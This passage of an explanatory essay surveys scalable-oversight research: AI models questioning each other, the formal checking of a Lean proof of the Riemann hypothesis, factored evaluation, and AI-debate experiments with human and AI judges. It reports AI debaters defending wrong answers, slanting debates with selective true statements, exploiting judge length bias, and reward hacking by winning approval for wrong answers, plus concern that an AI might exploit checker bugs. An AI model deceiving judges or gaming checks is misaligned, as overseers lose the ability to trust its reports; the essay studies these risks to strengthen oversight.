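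On the science questions, Haiku was more than four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. On the harder questions, it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It accepted wrong answers slightly more often, but that difference may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A human novice could easily do the same.

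They also gave Sonnet the right answers to the science questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6 percent of these wrong answers, and 9 percent when they told Sonnet it was arguing with a smaller model. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two kinds of deception.

The simulations show how well one AI can question another, which is closer to an ordinary conversation than to an interactive proof. They do not test the guarantees, because the questioning models chose their own questions instead of using random checks with a known chance of exposing an error, and did not apply the threshold for accepting a claim.

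### A proof of 17 million lines

Checking a few random lines of a long proof would almost certainly miss a single mistake. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published on 20 November 2026 has about 17 million lines. If one of them were wrong, someone who checked 59 lines at random would have about one chance in 290,000 of finding it.

Computers checked the whole proof instead. Alpöge had produced it with Claude in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

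The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. They did not need to read 17 million lines, but they had to make sure that the computers had checked the right thing.

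| What could have gone wrong | What people did about it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement might not match the Riemann hypothesis. | Experts in Lean and number theory examined it. |
| The code might prove some other statement. | Two independent programs compared its theorem with the one in Mathlib. |
| The proof might assume something that nobody has proved. | They listed its assumptions and found only Lean's three standard ones. |
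| The checking program might have a bug. | They used several programs by different people, written in different languages. |
| The code might interfere with the check. | They exported the proof to a file that could not run any code, and checked that. |

The formal statement matters most, because no program can tell whether it matches what mathematicians mean. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (an input for which its value is zero) has a real part of ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added this statement to Mathlib before there was a proof, so Claude could not choose wording that would be easier to prove.

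Alpöge also proved a more general hypothesis about related functions, and the release supplied its own formal statements of it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and shows that changing one symbol can make a statement false. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Some of these functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0, so "greater than or equal to" would have made both statements false.

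Mistakes like this are easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The faulty code also allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. For example, if the code required *n* to be both above and below 3, the theorem would be true because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

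A paper can also claim more than its accompanying proof shows, even if the proof is valid. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed that it did.

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case because its statement is short. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the building blocks of finite symmetry, takes far more code to state. The blog Xena reports that in an AI-generated proof by the company Axiom, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since an incorrect list of groups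 would probably have made the theorem false.

People also have to trust the checking programs. Powerful AI models found several bugs in these programs in 2026, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), and some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an AI try this without being told to, but still wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

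The mathematicians Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran some of the checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of AI models that had found the proof. Claude only helped to run checking programs that other people had written. It would have been a serious weakness if they had asked Claude for its opinion of the proof instead. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the work.

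Mathematicians could be certain of the result well before they understood the proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. Someone who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true did not need to wait for the guide, but mathematicians who want to use the new ideas elsewhere need an explanation they can follow.

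### Judgements that do not split into decisive parts

Every step of a formal proof is either valid or invalid, but few everyday arguments are this clear-cut. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an ordinary argument by each checking small parts of it, a method called factored evaluation. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made 24 true and 25 false claims about them. They supported each claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and other experts chose quotations to rebut them. Each participant judged individual steps without seeing the rest of the argument or the full review. If the participants' combined rating of any step was too low, the method rejected the whole claim.

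People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full set of steps, the method accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, but the researchers had chosen the settings afterwards to give few false acceptances. With more ordinary settings, it accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked missing evidence. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The supporting steps showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was pleased the film was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased about its artistic view of history, not its politics. The steps looked sound, and the critics could not point out the gap because they could reply only with quotations.

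True claims failed partly because the evidence for them was spread over whole paragraphs. A reviewer may show that a film is good by describing many scenes without saying so, and then no short quotation proves it. Better instructions and larger arguments might have helped, as Ought hoped, but a judge would still have to decide what the scenes together show about the film. A conference organiser doesn't have to make that kind of judgement, because a single clash shows that the schedule is wrong.

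Researchers face similar judgements when they decide whether an advanced AI system is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Splitting up such a task may only produce smaller fuzzy tasks. For example, someone assessing a new system might have to decide how much an experiment on a different model reveals about it. Splitting still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody yet knows how often they are.

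Even if people judge every part correctly, they can combine the parts wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose each result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is not. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds that it is safe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if they all rest on the same untested assumption, the ten papers may provide little more evidence than one, and only about double the odds. Someone who started with even odds would be 99.9 percent sure in the first case and about 67 percent sure in the second. Rechecking the papers one at a time would not reveal the problem if each was right about its own result.

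Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen but do not measure how often. They suggest testing possible solutions by giving non-experts questions that experts can already answer and seeing whether a method of splitting up the questions helps.

For many everyday decisions, small checks can show that advice is wrong but not that it is right. If an AI recommends buying a house, the buyer can look up the flood map, the legal title and recent prices nearby. A bad result on any of these may be enough to reject the advice. If everything checks out, the buyer still has to decide whether the bigger garden is worth a longer commute, and no list of requirements settles that.

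## Do opposing arguments help a judge who knows less than the arguers?

A buyer who still can't decide whether a house is worth the price could ask a second AI to argue against buying it. That AI would benefit from mentioning the road planned behind the garden, which an AI arguing for the house would gain nothing by bringing up. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through such debates. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

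The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An honest opponent can refute a false argument by exposing one flaw, so a liar has to defend every part of it.

Irving and his co-authors give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 below one million, but suppose an AI called Alice says there are 78,500. Alice must then say how many are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and the opposing AI, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After 20 splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Bob leads the judge to the error, whereas the judge in an interactive proof relies on random questions to expose it.

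The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The two sides are about equally capable. A much stronger liar might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.
- The opponent can find the flaw and gains by pointing it out.
- The judge can recognise the flaw once someone points it out, even if the false claim fits what the judge already believes.
- Neither side can fake the evidence. Nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if neither side can show the coin.
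- The judge can follow the debate to the end.

Irving and colleagues tested debate with a small image-recognition program as the judge. Two players disagreed about which digit a handwritten image showed, and took turns revealing six pixels to the program. The program recognised 59.4 percent of the digits when it was shown six random pixels instead. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the debates when the liar had to name one false digit at the start, but 74.4 percent when the liar did not have to name a digit and won with any wrong verdict.

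### Experiments with people as judges

In early experiments, opposing arguments did not clearly help human judges. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a long science fiction story. The workers did better when they saw short quotations chosen by people who had read the story, but written arguments for the two answers gave no clear further benefit. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments, selected the 16 best of 32 judges, and gave them up to five minutes with the story, but the arguments still did not help.

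In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges could not read the stories and saw only the arguments and short, software-verified quotations. The 19 participants, who included 12 student debaters and six of the researchers, took turns as judges and debaters. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time. The judge could question the arguers in both arrangements.

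When people did the arguing, judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40 percent of the time. In about half of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 percent of the debate mistakes, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. These breakdowns are based on only about 25 mistakes in each arrangement. The researchers introduced consultancy several months after the debates began, when the mix of participants was different, so the comparison was not fully controlled.

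Debate made no significant difference to judges' accuracy when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74 percent if it defended the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the stories, and found that debate helped human judges more than consultancy did. AI judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because the added persuasiveness helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

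Judges have no prior opinions about an unfamiliar story, so *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They judged each claim before and after an exchange with GPT-4o, which could cite relevant sources. Among participants with mainstream views, final accuracy was 71 percent with debate and 56 percent with consultancy. Among sceptics, the figures were 69 and 64 percent, and the difference was not significant.

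People judged a single AI adviser poorly. They ended up accepting the consultant's position about 84 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. When a wrong consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time. Judges' confidence had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. The consultancy score was worse than the 0.25 that judges would have received for always being 50 percent sure.

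Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent trial with no hidden text, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Each person judged one exchange, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued either both sides in short turns or one side as a consultant. The table shows the final accuracy of human judges in four of these experiments. The questions differed, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

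| Experiment | Who argued | What judges could read besides the arguments | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Paid writers | The story, for up to five minutes, and quotations | 75% (no arguments) | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
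| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sources cited by the AI | 60% (consultancy) | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 49% (consultancy) | 58% |

The title of the 2026 paper overstates its results. Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41 to 58 percent, which was statistically significant, but a group that starts below 50 percent would also improve by guessing again. The percentages imply that about 53 of 92 people ended up right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. Two other groups read debates and then discussed them. Reading the debates raised their accuracy from 52 to 63 percent and from 50 to 54 percent, but neither increase was significant after correction for the number of tests. Debate probably helped, since all three groups improved, but about two in five people were still wrong afterward.

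The judges' confidence was somewhat informative. Among those who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate, 75 percent were right. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers into group votes weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65 percent of the time. But the researchers wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts verify them.

### Knowing more and thinking better

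Experimenters hid texts from judges because it was hard to find arguers who could think better than people. In 2018, language models could barely hold a conversation, so Irving and colleagues suggested making the arguers better informed instead, by giving them information that the judge could not see. Hiding the text also gives researchers a known right answer that the judge can't work out alone.

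Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call a gap in information a poor substitute for a gap in capability, because a judge can close an information gap by reading one sentence. If two debaters disagree about whether a spaceship in a story landed on the Moon, a verified quotation from the story may settle it. But a layperson can have every line of a proof that two mathematicians disagree about and still not know who is right.

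Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the passage. Some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments may therefore come from finding evidence rather than from better judgement. The early experiments fit this explanation, since quotations helped people who were short of time but arguments did not.

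An opponent can still help by finding evidence. An AI may have read thousands of medical papers that its user will never read, and an opponent could cite one that contradicts the AI's advice. The user would need a way to confirm that the paper is real, as the software did for quotations from the stories.

The COVID-19 and science experiments come closer to testing a gap in expertise, but their questions were mostly about facts. None of these trials tested people on long chains of reasoning they could not follow. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters could reduce such reasoning to steps so small that a judge could check them without understanding the subject. Someone who doesn't know what a cyclic group is can still see that if all cyclic groups are abelian and this group is cyclic, then this group is abelian. Whether people can do this reliably across a long technical debate is an open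 question, as Irving and colleagues acknowledged.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest debater may be unable to find the flaw in a false argument. According to UK AISI, dishonest debaters in OpenAI experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020 could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

Suppose a dishonest AI makes a 100-step argument. Its opponent suspects the conclusion is false but cannot tell which step is wrong, because each one looks 99 percent likely to be right. If the opponent has to name a faulty step, it will probably choose a sound one and lose. The judge may then take the failure to find a flaw as evidence that there isn't one.

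Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguous language. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, without access to the later argument. If the opponent has since changed the meaning of a word, the copy's answer will probably conflict with the opponent's current one. This is hard to test fully with human debaters because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind.

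Theorists have also tried to make it easier for the honest side to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, under certain rules, the side arguing for the correct answer has a winning strategy that needs only a manageable amount of computation. But the proof covers only answers that can be reached by a known procedure, and an AI may reach an answer in a way that neither side can set out step by step.

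In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate for arguments with flaws that are hard to find. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to identify the false one. In the example above, the opponent could honestly give each step a 99 percent chance of being right. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is only 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰).

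The example also shows why small errors in the estimates matter. If each step were 99.9 percent likely to be right, the whole argument would have a 90 percent chance of being right. UK AISI notes that such methods depend on small changes in the inputs not drastically changing the outputs. In its research agenda, it describes prover-estimator debate as untested and asks researchers to try it with people.

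### True statements that steer the judge

A debate can end with the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose two AIs debate whether a type of medicine is safe, and it is. The AI arguing that it is safe could win by citing only successful trials of one brand. Every statement it made would be true, but the judge might come away thinking that this brand was better than the others.

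*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse how a debater with a hidden aim can slant a debate using true statements. The debater can usually win in several ways, so it can choose which true statements to make, and how to frame and order them, to serve that aim. In the model, a small slant does not change who wins, but its effects can add up over many rounds.

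The opponent could point out the one-sided examples, but it gains nothing by doing so if they don't affect who wins. As a remedy, Holland et al. propose checking for a slant that persists over several rounds. This limits the strategy they studied but makes more work for the judge. The model shows that such steering is possible, but not how often AI systems would attempt it or how strongly it would affect people.

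### AI systems as judges

People cannot judge every debate needed to train an AI, so developers may use weaker AI models as judges. These models don't always respond to debate the way people do.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge had access to all the relevant information. Debate raised the scores of three of the five judges by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It made no significant difference to the other two.

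In the three successful pairs, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of the unsuccessful judges did its own checking in at least 67 percent of those from consultancy, but in no more than 31 percent of those from debate. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs.

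A single critique helped the judge almost as much as a longer exchange, but in the human debates about stories, stopping after one round was a common source of error. A judge that can test a program against the critic's example may not need a reply.

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. Accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72 to 48 percent for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. The better models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

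Judges may sometimes do better when the arguers cooperate than when they oppose each other. Jiang and colleagues had two AI models with different answers look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers if persuaded. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with standard debate. But the method assumes both models are trying to find the truth. A judge who accepts whatever they agree on has no protection if they agree on a mistake or are both dishonest.

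Debate also has to work when AI systems train to win it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, much as the models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval did. The judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic, and stayed near its peak for longer. A model trained on verified answers reached 77.3 percent.

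The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long replies. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short limit can also cut a useful explanation. People may need similar protection, since long AI messages packed with factual claims also persuade them.

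The model learned to fool the judge sooner when the judge was weaker, but Kenton and colleagues could compensate by adding another round of debate. Extra rounds may not be enough if the gap in ability keeps growing. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.
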